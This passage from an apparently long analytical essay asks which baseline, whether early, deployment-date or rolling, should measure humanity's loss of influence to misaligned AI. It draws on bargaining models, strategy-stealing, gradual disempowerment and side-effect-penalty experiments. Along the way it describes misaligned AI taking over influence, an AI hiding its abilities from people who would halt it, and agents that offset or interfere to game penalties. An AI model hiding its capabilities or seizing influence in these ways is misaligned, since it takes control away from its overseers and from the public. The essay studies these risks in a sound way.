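| Pre-AI payoff, AI has all bargaining power | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
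| 90% share, at least | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The figures mean little in isolation, because *α* depends on the units of the two payoffs. Multiplying the human payoff by ten would turn the 0.94 into 0.61 without changing anyone's behaviour. The requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units. That conclusion assumes the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. In the parameter sweep, about 42% of cases needed an *α* of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value stayed constant.

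One objection to the premise is that growth reduces the share of resources people need. If *s* rises as fast as *κ*, that share shrinks as fast as the AI's use for resources grows, and the requirement levels off well below 1. With *s* equal to *κ*, for example, the figure in the second row would stay at 0.73 however capable the AI became. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that *s* can keep up with *κ*, since people need some land, food and energy whatever the technology. He adds that an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to provide what they need just because it is a small share.

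The AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that if it can get what it wants without touching anything people have, *δ* is zero and people keep their old payoff. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources. Others expect the law to protect people even if AI has no use for them. Mohseni replies that once humans have lost their leverage, the law will have to be enforced either by another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or by a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment.

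Mitochondria, which produce energy for cells, have lived inside much larger hosts for a very long time. This seems to be a counterexample, but their hosts still need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a substitute for what they did. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

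Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about an AI that gives human welfare no weight. If several such AIs compete and people can move between them, one that takes too much drives people away. A patient AI without rivals will still leave people part of what they make so that there is more to take later. If it has no lasting interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so it has to pay in advance for anything more. Human welfare is lower in each successive case, but none ends in catastrophe.

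All three cases require that people produce something the AI wants. Thompson and Mohseni mainly differ over whether people will continue to do so. When *θ* reaches 1 in Mohseni's model, people add nothing, so the AI would lose nothing if they carried out a threat to stop working. Even if Thompson is right, his argument shows only that people would survive and keep some of their output, which is far less than the early baseline requires.

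### Promising early

An AI that is about to become more powerful can't easily make a believable promise, because it may later have no reason to keep today's terms. Mohseni's Proposition 5 models this problem over two periods. After the first, people can stop AI from becoming more capable and independent, and keep their current terms. If they continue, the two sides bargain again with the AI in a stronger position, so people halt whenever they expect the new terms to be worse. Sometimes this prevents a deal that would have suited both sides. If the AI can commit in the first period to a share for the second, people never halt when such a deal exists.

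In his worked example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and *s* rises from 3 to 10. An AI with an *α* of 0.8 gives people all the resources in the first period, for a payoff of about 0.95. In the second period, 30% of the resources would give them the same payoff, so they would do well to accept a believable promise of slightly more than 30%. Without such a promise, they halt wastefully in 86% of the second-period conditions he tried, compared with 65% when the AI does not care about them at all. Moderate care makes halting more common in this example because people get better terms in the first period and so have more to lose by going on. The waste disappears once *α* is slightly above 0.995.

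A critic who applies the early baseline to humanity's share would count the 30% deal as a loss of 70 percentage points. Someone who cares about living standards would call it a fair exchange, and both sides would lose something without it.

For either standard, when the promise is made matters more than the date it refers to. An agreement signed late could still use the shares of the year 2000, but its terms would reflect bargaining power at the time of signing, and it would have to bind a party that might outthink its enforcers. Mohseni concludes that people should build devices for committing AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition. Two of his other results complicate this advice. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage, and a capable AI may hide its abilities from people who would halt it.

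He measures outcomes against the pre-AI payoff because he is testing the hope that AI will leave people better off than they would be without it. He does not claim that this payoff is what such a promise should contain, and he notes that some outcomes would rate differently under a standard of fair division. With *s* at 10, restoring the old payoff takes a tenth of all resources, which might be a very small part of what people could obtain while AI still depends on them.

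## Fixing shares at the moment powerful AI is deployed

The early baseline can demand more than anyone is able to deliver. Strategy-stealing protects a share only while people have aligned AI that can match their rivals, and it can't restore what they lost before they had any. The best argument for a deployment baseline starts from this limit:

1. Once humans have aligned AI about as capable as any rival AI, they can expect to keep whatever share they then hold.
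2. Before that, strategy-stealing gives them no such expectation.
3. Humanity's baseline should be the earliest share that the argument can promise to preserve.
4. Humans get such AI when developers first deploy powerful AI.
5. So the baseline should be the share that humans hold at deployment.

Line 1 is the strategy-stealing argument itself, but whether it holds depends on which humans have aligned AI. Suppose the public holds 80% of influence, AI developers 18% and misaligned AI 2%, and only the developers have aligned AI. Developers and misaligned AI both double their influence relative to the public every three months. After a year, developers hold 72%, misaligned AI 8% and the public 20%. Developers still have nine times as much influence as misaligned AI, so their AI has kept up with it, but humanity's share has dropped from 98% to 92%. The argument supports keeping the full 98% only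 if equally good aligned AI works for the public too. Parity also has to last, because shares will start to change again if a misaligned system later outperforms any AI that humans can align.

Line 2 is true, but people without aligned AI may have other ways to protect their share. For example, they own the computers a misaligned system would run on, and can refuse to deploy it or switch it off while it is still weak. Some losses before parity are therefore avoidable, and it is not obvious why a baseline should ignore them.

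The argument depends mostly on line 3. In its favour, a standard that nobody can meet is little help to someone deciding what to do next. But such a standard can still be used to measure a loss. An insurer values a house as it stood before a fire to work out the size of the loss, even though nobody can undo the fire. Someone who asks how much damage misaligned AI has done also wants to know the size of a loss, and they can't get that from the share that aligned AI can protect from now on.

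Line 4 treats deployment as a single event that brings aligned AI with it, which is doubtful on both counts.

### Four candidates for one date

Deployment could mean the first use of a powerful model inside the company that built it, the model's general release, the arrival of AI that does most AI research, or the arrival of AI that no longer needs human labour.

Even internal use comes in stages, some of which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described in a November 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had delayed "full internal deployment" of one frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lotz (2026) reported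 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. A single model can therefore have separate dates for limited use by staff, full use by staff, capabilities research and public release.

The choice among these dates affects who benefits. Between internal use and release, a company has a tool that its customers lack. Any influence it gained in that period would count as an increase over its starting share if the baseline were set at first internal use, but as part of that starting share if the baseline were set at general release.

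Outsiders would also struggle to date internal use. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anyone checking a baseline set at first internal use would need records that the company has reasons to keep secret.

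There is also no clear date when AI starts doing most AI research. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei describes using AI to improve the next generation of AI as "a broad spectrum of activities", ranging from writing code for filtering data, which models have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer a sharper test for full automation, which is whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect AI to pass this test in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. But they cite METR's estimate that Anthropic already makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

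AI that needs no human labour would probably come later still. Lifland and his co-authors estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, but such AI might still need people to build power stations and repair machines. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people keep the leverage they get from working until AI needs no human labour at all, so fixing shares at that point makes sense for someone who cares mainly about bargaining power.

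None of the four dates has to coincide with the arrival of aligned AI. A company could release a powerful misaligned model years before anyone knew how to align one, or aligned AI could match every rival long before AI could function without human work.

### Choosing a level of ability instead

A defender could define the deployment date by a level of ability instead of an event. An obvious measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The deployment date could be the day a model's horizon first passed, say, 20 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

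This date would be less exact than it sounds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, such an error could make the date more than four months too early or too late.

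The choice of tasks can move the date even further. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports estimates by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal company data on real-world tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Even if real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would need about 18 months to grow 33-fold.

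A time horizon is also weak evidence of how much influence a model could gain. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Gaining money or political office often takes the kind of judgment needed to design a good evaluation. Successive doublings of the time horizon don't represent equal advances in ability either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

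### When aligned AI arrives a year late

Suppose that aligned AI arrives a year after powerful misaligned AI. The misaligned AI starts with 1% of influence, so the odds are 1:99. For a year, humans have nothing to match it with, and its influence doubles relative to theirs every three months:

1:99 → 2:99 → 4:99 → 8:99 → 16:99

It now holds 16/115 of all influence, or about 14%, and humans hold about 86%. Aligned AI of equal ability then arrives, humans begin to match their rival's strategies, and the shares stop moving. (Strictly, Taylor's theorem gives a floor of six sevenths, or 85.7%.)

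The three-month doubling time is invented. It happens to be close to METR's 3.6 months, but METR measures the length of tasks, and a system that can do tasks twice as long does not necessarily have twice the influence.

The result depends heavily on how late aligned AI arrives. After a delay of *L* months, the ratio of misaligned AI's share to humanity's is 2^(*L*/3) to 99. Misaligned AI therefore holds only about 4% after six months, but 39% after 18. From about the twentieth month, humans hold a minority share, so Taylor's theorem no longer helps them.

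*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that already knew how to align its models might catch up with a misaligned rival in about that time. If nobody knew how, the delay could be much longer, because catching up in ability would only produce another misaligned system.

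Slowing down could lengthen or shorten the delay before aligned AI arrives. According to the same passage, Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment. In the example, if such a pause brought aligned AI forward by six weeks, misaligned AI's share would be about 10.5% when aligned AI arrived. But if a careful developer paused while misaligned AI kept gaining, and aligned AI came six weeks later as a result, that share would be about 18%.

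The candidate dates now give different baselines. The timings below are also invented.

| Month | Event | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First internal use | 99% |
| 3 | General release | 98% |
| 9 | AI does most AI research | 92.5% |
| 12 | Aligned AI catches up | 86% |
| 24 | AI no longer needs human labour | 86% |

### A baseline of 99% or 86%

In the example, humans held 99% of influence when developers first deployed powerful AI, but only 86% when aligned AI arrived a year later. The argument for fixing shares at deployment supports the 86% figure, because it relies on strategy-stealing, which doesn't cover the year before aligned AI arrived.

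86% is the correct starting point for a forecast, but it is seriously flawed as a standard because it falls the longer aligned AI takes to arrive. If aligned AI had come two years late, the baseline would have been 28%, and humans who kept 28% would count as having lost nothing. A developer that released a misaligned system and then took two years to build an aligned one would pass the same test as a developer that released nothing until it had solved alignment.

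A baseline of 99% counts the 13 points that humans lost during the year, but the reason for counting them applies equally to the first 1%, which also went to a system that nobody meant to give it to. One might defend the deployment date on the grounds that deployment is a decision, and whoever makes it is responsible for what follows. This is a better reason to care about the date than the argument from strategy-stealing, but it supports using the shares just before the decision, when the new system had no influence and humanity held 100%, assuming that no earlier misaligned system had hidden holdings. The deployment baseline would then be the same as the early one for humanity as a whole, and the two would differ only in how they divided influence among people.

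### A window instead of a date

Some defenders might say that the exact date is unimportant and that any date in a short window will do. Whether this is true depends on how fast shares are changing. If the odds double every *T* months and misaligned AI holds a fraction *s* of all influence, then its share grows each month by about

(0.69/*T*) × *s* × (1 − *s*).

With a doubling time of three months, misaligned AI that holds 1% of influence gains about 0.2 percentage points in a month, so a one-month disagreement about the date hardly matters. At 14% it gains nearly 3 points a month, and at 50% almost 6.

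The reply works well when influence shifts slowly. In Trammell and Patel's figures, the ratio of American corporate capital in private firms to the rest has doubled roughly every 18 years. At that pace, moving the date by a year changes the baseline share by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Shares of influence might change much faster after powerful AI arrives. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress, without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He still considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable, because such a shortage could slow progress later. Even if AI became more capable very quickly, shares of influence could change more slowly, since factories take years to build and elections happen on fixed dates.

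The window might also be too long for the reply to help. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a new model to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which would put the two dates at least six weeks further apart. The longer gap would do little harm if the rule also slowed shifts in influence, but misaligned systems already in use could keep gaining influence while developers waited.

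When shares are changing fast, a defender of this approach can still offer a range of baselines, which in the example runs from 86% to 99%. If humans end up with 80%, they have lost share since every candidate date. If they end up with 90%, they have lost share since first internal use but gained it since aligned AI caught up, so someone still has to choose between those two dates. Announcing the range of dates in advance would not settle which one to use, and it would give everyone a reason to grab influence before the last date passed.

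## Updating the baseline continuously

A critic who uses a rolling baseline never has to choose between 99% and 86%, because she compares each period only with the one before it. The strategy-stealing argument works in much the same way.

### An argument without memory

The argument starts from whatever shares exist when someone applies it, so earlier shares don't affect the forecast. Two worlds in which humans hold 80% of influence get the same forecast, even if humans held 100% a year ago in one and 60% in the other. If humanity kept repeating the mistake described in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, losing a tenth of its remaining power each time, it could expect to keep 90% of its original power after the first mistake, 81% after the second and about 73% after the third.

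Someone judging the outcome may still care about past shares. Christiano listed a one-time advantage as a possible failure but thought it would not change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the potential value of the universe. Both can be right, since people can keep copying strategies with their reduced share but will still have lost part of what they had.

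### Trade, gifts and new people

A rolling baseline handles ordinary changes better than a fixed date does. Suppose a farmer sells a tenth of her land to a neighbour and spends the money on a long holiday. Under a fixed early baseline, she counts as short of influence for the rest of her life, although she wanted the sale and enjoyed the holiday. Under a rolling baseline, the shortfall disappears after one period, and nobody has to reverse the sale to satisfy the rule. The same is true if she gives the land away. A child born this year has no share in last year's figures, but whatever she holds by next year becomes her baseline. When someone dies, the heirs' baseline is whatever they received, so calculating it doesn't require a theory of inheritance.

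These merits come from forgetting, however, and a critic who forgets the farmer's sale after a year will forget a theft after a year too. The rule also forbids the sale when it happens. One party's share can rise only if another's falls, so if nobody's share may ever fall from one period to the next, nobody's share can change at all, and the rolling rule is as rigid as a fixed date. A critic could exempt transfers to which both sides agreed, but she would then be judging by consent, and the same exemption would work as well with a fixed date.

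### Strict until someone breaks it

For a single group, such as humanity as a whole, the rolling rule is at least as strict as a fixed date as long as nobody breaks it, because a group that never falls below last period's share never falls below its original share either. The rolling rule also forbids some losses that a fixed date would allow. For example, a group that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 85% is still above its original share, but it has broken the rolling rule by losing five points.

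The order changes after a breach. In this invented example, humanity loses 20 points to misaligned AI in year 1 and recovers 5 of them in year 3.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's share | 90% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Shortfall, fixed baseline of year 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Shortfall, rolling baseline | – | 20 | 0 | −5 |

By year 2, a critic who uses the rolling rule has nothing left to complain about. With the fixed baseline she can go on asking for repair until humans are back at 90%. The rolling rule even counts against repair, since whoever gives back 5 points in year 3 is 5 points short of their own share in year 2. Someone who seizes influence has to put up with one period of complaint, after which the gain is part of the baseline. (Regulators create a similar incentive when they update emissions permits to match recent output.)

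Forgiveness has some merit. If humans have no way to recover the 20 points, repeating the complaint every year achieves little, and trying to recover them by force might do more harm than good. These are reasons not to pursue a claim, but they don't show that the loss was smaller than 20 points, or that a critic should stop counting it in the one period when misaligned AI took nothing.

### One per cent at a time

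In practice a critic would have to tolerate small losses, because nobody can measure influence exactly and shares move a little all the time. Suppose she tolerates the loss of a fraction *ε* of a group's share in each period. After *n* periods, the group may have only

(1 − *ε*)^*n* × *s*(0)

without ever having broken the rule. The table shows how much of its original share a group could have left if the tolerated loss is 1%.

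| Tolerated loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 10 years | Half is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 99% | 90% | 69 years |
| 1% a month | 89% | 30% | under 6 years |
| 1% a day | 3% | almost nothing | 69 days |

The critic has avoided choosing a date, but she must now choose the length of a period, which affects the result at least as much. Nothing in the strategy-stealing argument favours a year over a month. She could work backwards from the total loss she is willing to accept. For a group to keep 90% of its original share after a century, she could tolerate a loss of only about 0.1% a year. But she would then be protecting 90% of what the group held at the start, which amounts to using a fixed baseline with a yearly limit on losses.

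Measurement errors make this worse. If an annual survey of influence is accurate to within one percentage point, nobody can detect a loss of half a point a year by comparing each survey with the last. After ten years the loss is five points, which is obvious when the latest survey is compared with the first.

### Small steps that people choose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way losses like these might build up without any AI system trying to seize power.

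1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work.
2. As AI replaces human work, governments and companies have less need to keep people productive and content, and people have less leverage over them.
3. Companies and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to competitors that do not.
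4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
5. So people could permanently lose their influence even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, according to the figures they use, so a government that wants tax revenue has good reason to care whether its citizens can work. If most revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken. They compare such governments to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

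In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, and rapid growth may hide the change. A rolling baseline would help hide it, because it compares each year only with the last. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve loans, and a ministry might let one draft regulations. Each decision is made for a sensible reason and reduces humanity's share only slightly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at this scale as the compounding of many local delegations, many of them rational. A critic using a rolling baseline would find little wrong in any year, just as a loss of 1% a month looks harmless.

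Delegating a decision does not always reduce a person's influence, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats deference to an AI system as not inherently a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at some moment from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain it. A business owner who can dismiss her AI manager tomorrow has given up much less than one who no longer understands her accounts. But people can lose the ability to take decisions back gradually, through a series of small steps. The delegation that makes the others irreversible may look no different from those before it, and a rolling baseline gives it no extra weight.

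### Would people notice?

Some critics expect people to see the losses coming and correct course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem, unlike a coup or a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand it and use powerful AI against it. Humans will lose their wages, but if AI systems earn none either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, so humanity's fraction need not fall. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. These leaders are few enough to strike a deal and would face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The paper accepts that power might become extremely concentrated among humans. If alignment is solved, it considers the disempowerment of all humans about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned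 AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but the king now has little say in what it collects or how the money is used. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and only afterwards did British monarchs give up the rest of their powers when Parliament asked. This is a fair objection to the idea of a seamless decline, but on the commenter's own account, the later monarchs gave way peacefully because of what had happened to earlier ones. A king who compared his powers only with his father's would have seen a modest concession and missed that almost all the powers Charles I once held were gone.

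Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and the resulting conflict can slow or reverse the spread of a technology. He concludes that more futures are possible than these scenarios allow. That seems right, and it weakens any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that opposition would succeed or start early enough.

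People might fail to act together even if each of them has an aligned AI. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reader suggested that AI representatives aligned with individual people would largely solve the problem. One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, if each company gains by replacing its managers, each owner's aligned AI may advise her to do so, even though all the owners would be better off if none did.

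*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the strongest case it can against its own view. In this scenario, the few people who see what is happening could keep their share of wealth by copying the strategies of the most successful AI systems, but by then they own less than 1% of it. If people decide by vote what to do with the stars, copying strategies cannot turn this minority into a majority.

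The optimistic replies also depend on people comparing the present with a fairly distant past. A truthful adviser who warned only of losses since last month would rarely have much to say, and people are more likely to organise over what their parents had than over last month's change. If the critics are right that people will notice, that is a reason to keep a record of earlier shares rather than let each year's figures replace the last. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority, and suggests studying the change over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They note that researchers lack outside reference points for judging how well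 a society serves its members. Figures from earlier years could provide at least a crude one.

### Agents that should not break things

The closest formal study of the same choice comes from research on AI agents, most of it published between 2018 and 2021. The problem was how to stop an agent from causing needless damage while it does a task. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention vases. One solution is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

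reward − *β* × (distance between the current state and a baseline state),

where *β* sets how much the penalty matters. The designer then has to decide which state to use as the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three options.

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
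- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The starting-state baseline corresponds to fixing shares at a past date, and the inaction baseline corresponds to using a counterfactual. Stepwise inaction resembles the rolling baseline because it moves forward with every step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant when they revised their paper.

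Each of the two older baselines can give an agent a bad incentive. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In a small simulation they built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, but it may take the dish off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi.

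With the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior called offsetting. In another simulation, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

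They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each world, repeated this 20 times, and scored the results from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best possible. The results below are for a penalty based on how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world, with states that take longer to reach counting for less.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe |
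|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

Agents with a badly chosen baseline failed completely, scoring 0. They did worse than an agent with no penalty, which scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase.

The results also depended on how the penalty measured distance. One measure counted only how hard it was to return to the baseline state. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent using this measure left the sushi alone, but only because it could not return to that state whatever it did and so always received the maximum penalty. In a third simulation, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could either leave it where it could be moved back or jam it in a corner. The same measure failed there with all three baselines because it treated the two outcomes as equally bad. A good baseline does not make up for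 a poor distance measure, and this presumably holds for influence too.

### Delayed damage and desirable repair

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects, and so can the rolling baseline. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later. By then the baseline includes the vase on the belt, so the agent gets no penalty when it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing two predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, one with the vase on the belt and one without it. They penalize the agent for the difference as soon as it acts.

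A critic could treat influence in the same way. In the earlier example, misaligned AI gets 1% of influence and holds 14% a year later, when aligned AI arrives. A simple rolling baseline counts the original handover as a loss of one percentage point, but a critic with a forecast could object to the loss of all 14 on the day of the handover, when people might still be able to refuse it. She would need a good forecast, however, and people who want to hand over influence will often have a more optimistic one.

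Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that removing every incentive to offset goes too far. In their example, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With stepwise inaction and forecasts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it, so it has no reason to close it, even though its owner wants it to. They suggested that an agent ought to undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, and leave alone the results that were the point of the task, such as the rescued vase. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline, since no existing one drew this distinction.

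The rolling rule has the same defect, since it gives nobody a reason to return influence once a period has passed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that undoing a recent change is often good, but that undoing an old one can cause severe harm because people may have made plans that depend on it. They suggest a compromise in which an agent compares its plan for a limited period with doing nothing over the same period.

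A similar compromise for shares of influence would be to use the share from, say, ten years ago instead of last year's. Under a steady loss of 1% a year, a group would always be nearly 10% below its baseline, which is much easier to notice. A theft would count for ten years and then lapse, like a legal claim under a statute of limitations. But the critic would again have to choose how many years to look back, and a thief who waited ten years would keep everything they had taken.

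### What recent work uses, and where the comparison fails

These experiments are now mostly history, but researchers still use stepwise inaction. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because an agent is then penalized only once for each action and never for doing nothing. In their simulations, an agent can smash water vats in its way, some with a person trapped inside. In the simplest world with a trapped person, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left 99.7% of vats intact and almost never rescued anyone. When the researchers added a reward for helping others, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time. The baseline, which was the same in both cases, counted smashing a vat as a change but did not measure whether the change was worth making.

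In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a fixed baseline. He models a person who relies more on an AI system's advice the more she uses it, and compares what she attains now with what she could have attained at the start without the AI. In his model, a small influence at each step can add up to a large loss over a long period, and checking a limit on influence only once, at deployment, does not prevent this. He concedes that his baseline stays the same even though the person's own abilities get worse with disuse. A fixed baseline is better for measuring power lost in small steps, since a rolling one would record only the latest step.

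The analogy with shares of influence is imperfect in several ways. One is that stepwise inaction compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step, while the rolling baseline compares it with what people actually held one period earlier. In the example of the restaurant with a sushi conveyor belt, an agent that compared each moment with the one before would have a reason to stop the belt, because the sushi moves at every step. Similarly, the rolling baseline counts a region's shrinking share as a loss even when the cause is population growth in other regions.

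One could repair this by asking what shares would be now if AI systems had done nothing for the past year. Krakovna and colleagues could answer such questions because they gave their agents a perfect simulator of a very small world, but nobody has one for the world economy. Doing nothing also isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where it would probably cause a crash. If AI systems ran the power grid, a year in which they all stopped would be a poor guide to the influence people ought to have.

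The assumptions behind the baselines are also harder to accept at this scale. Turner and colleagues observe that using the starting state assumes the world already suits people's purposes, while using stepwise inaction assumes people keep rearranging the world as the agent acts. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect people to keep doing this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will be able to.

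Finally, any influence that one group regains has to come from another, whereas keeping a vase intact takes nothing from anyone. A designer can make an agent more careful about vases without deciding who deserves them, but a critic who wants to restore shares of influence has to say who should give them up, and the groups that hold them now may not be the ones that took them.

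## How an announced date changes behaviour before it

Comparing the three rules on invented figures leaves out how people might respond to the rules. If a rule will entitle everyone to keep whatever influence they hold on a known future date, everyone has a reason to gain more before then. Companies might release AI systems early, buy up computers or spend heavily on lobbying, purely to have a larger share by that date.

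A textbook model of contests gives an idea of the cost. Suppose *n* equally strong companies learn that on 1 January a rule will divide influence worth *V* among them, in proportion to what each has spent on acquiring it. Each company keeps spending until an extra dollar brings back only a dollar, which happens when each has spent

*V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*².

If ten companies compete for influence worth $100 billion, each spends $9 billion. Together they spend $90 billion, and each gets a tenth of the influence, just as it would have if each had spent one dollar. Some of the money might pay for useful products, but the companies as a group gain nothing from the contest.

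If the reference date has already passed, nobody can change the shares that count, so there is no point in spending to raise them. A rolling baseline starts a new contest every period, because what a company holds this year is its baseline for next year. Under a deployment baseline, AI developers partly control the date, however "deployment" is defined, so a developer could time it for when its own share was high.

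### Saving for the day AI arrives

Such a race can begin without any rule if people expect their holdings on some future date to matter. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work on an unknown date. In the model, wages then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it.

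1. Before transformative AI, productivity grows by 1.8% a year and every household earns the same wage.
2. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. If it does, productivity growth jumps to 30% a year and AI does all the work.
3. The total amount of labour stays the same, but each household's portion of it now depends on its capital on the day of arrival.
4. Each household therefore has two reasons to own capital. It earns a return, and it is a claim on AI labour.

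If a household owns capital *k* when AI arrives and the average household owns *K*, its portion of AI labour is proportional to

(*k*/*K*)^*λ*,

where *λ* measures how much wealth matters. If *λ* is 0, everyone gets the same portion. If *λ* is 1, a household with 10% more capital than everyone else gets 10% more AI labour. With a *λ* of 2 it gets 21% more, and with a *λ* of 4 about 46% more.

The second reason for owning capital adds a "strategic premium" to its value. For one extra unit of capital, the premium is roughly

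*p* × (*λ*/*k*) × (present value of all future wages of AI labour),

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives next year. Only capital counts towards the allocation, so someone who lends her money instead of buying capital gives up the premium, and borrowers have to compensate her. If they did not, everyone would want to borrow without limit and buy capital with the loan. Interest rates therefore rise above the ordinary return on capital.

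Maresca took the yearly chances of transformative AI arriving from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users consider arrival in the next few years more likely than Cotra does. The table shows interest rates in the first year after households start to expect it.

| *λ* | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
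|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
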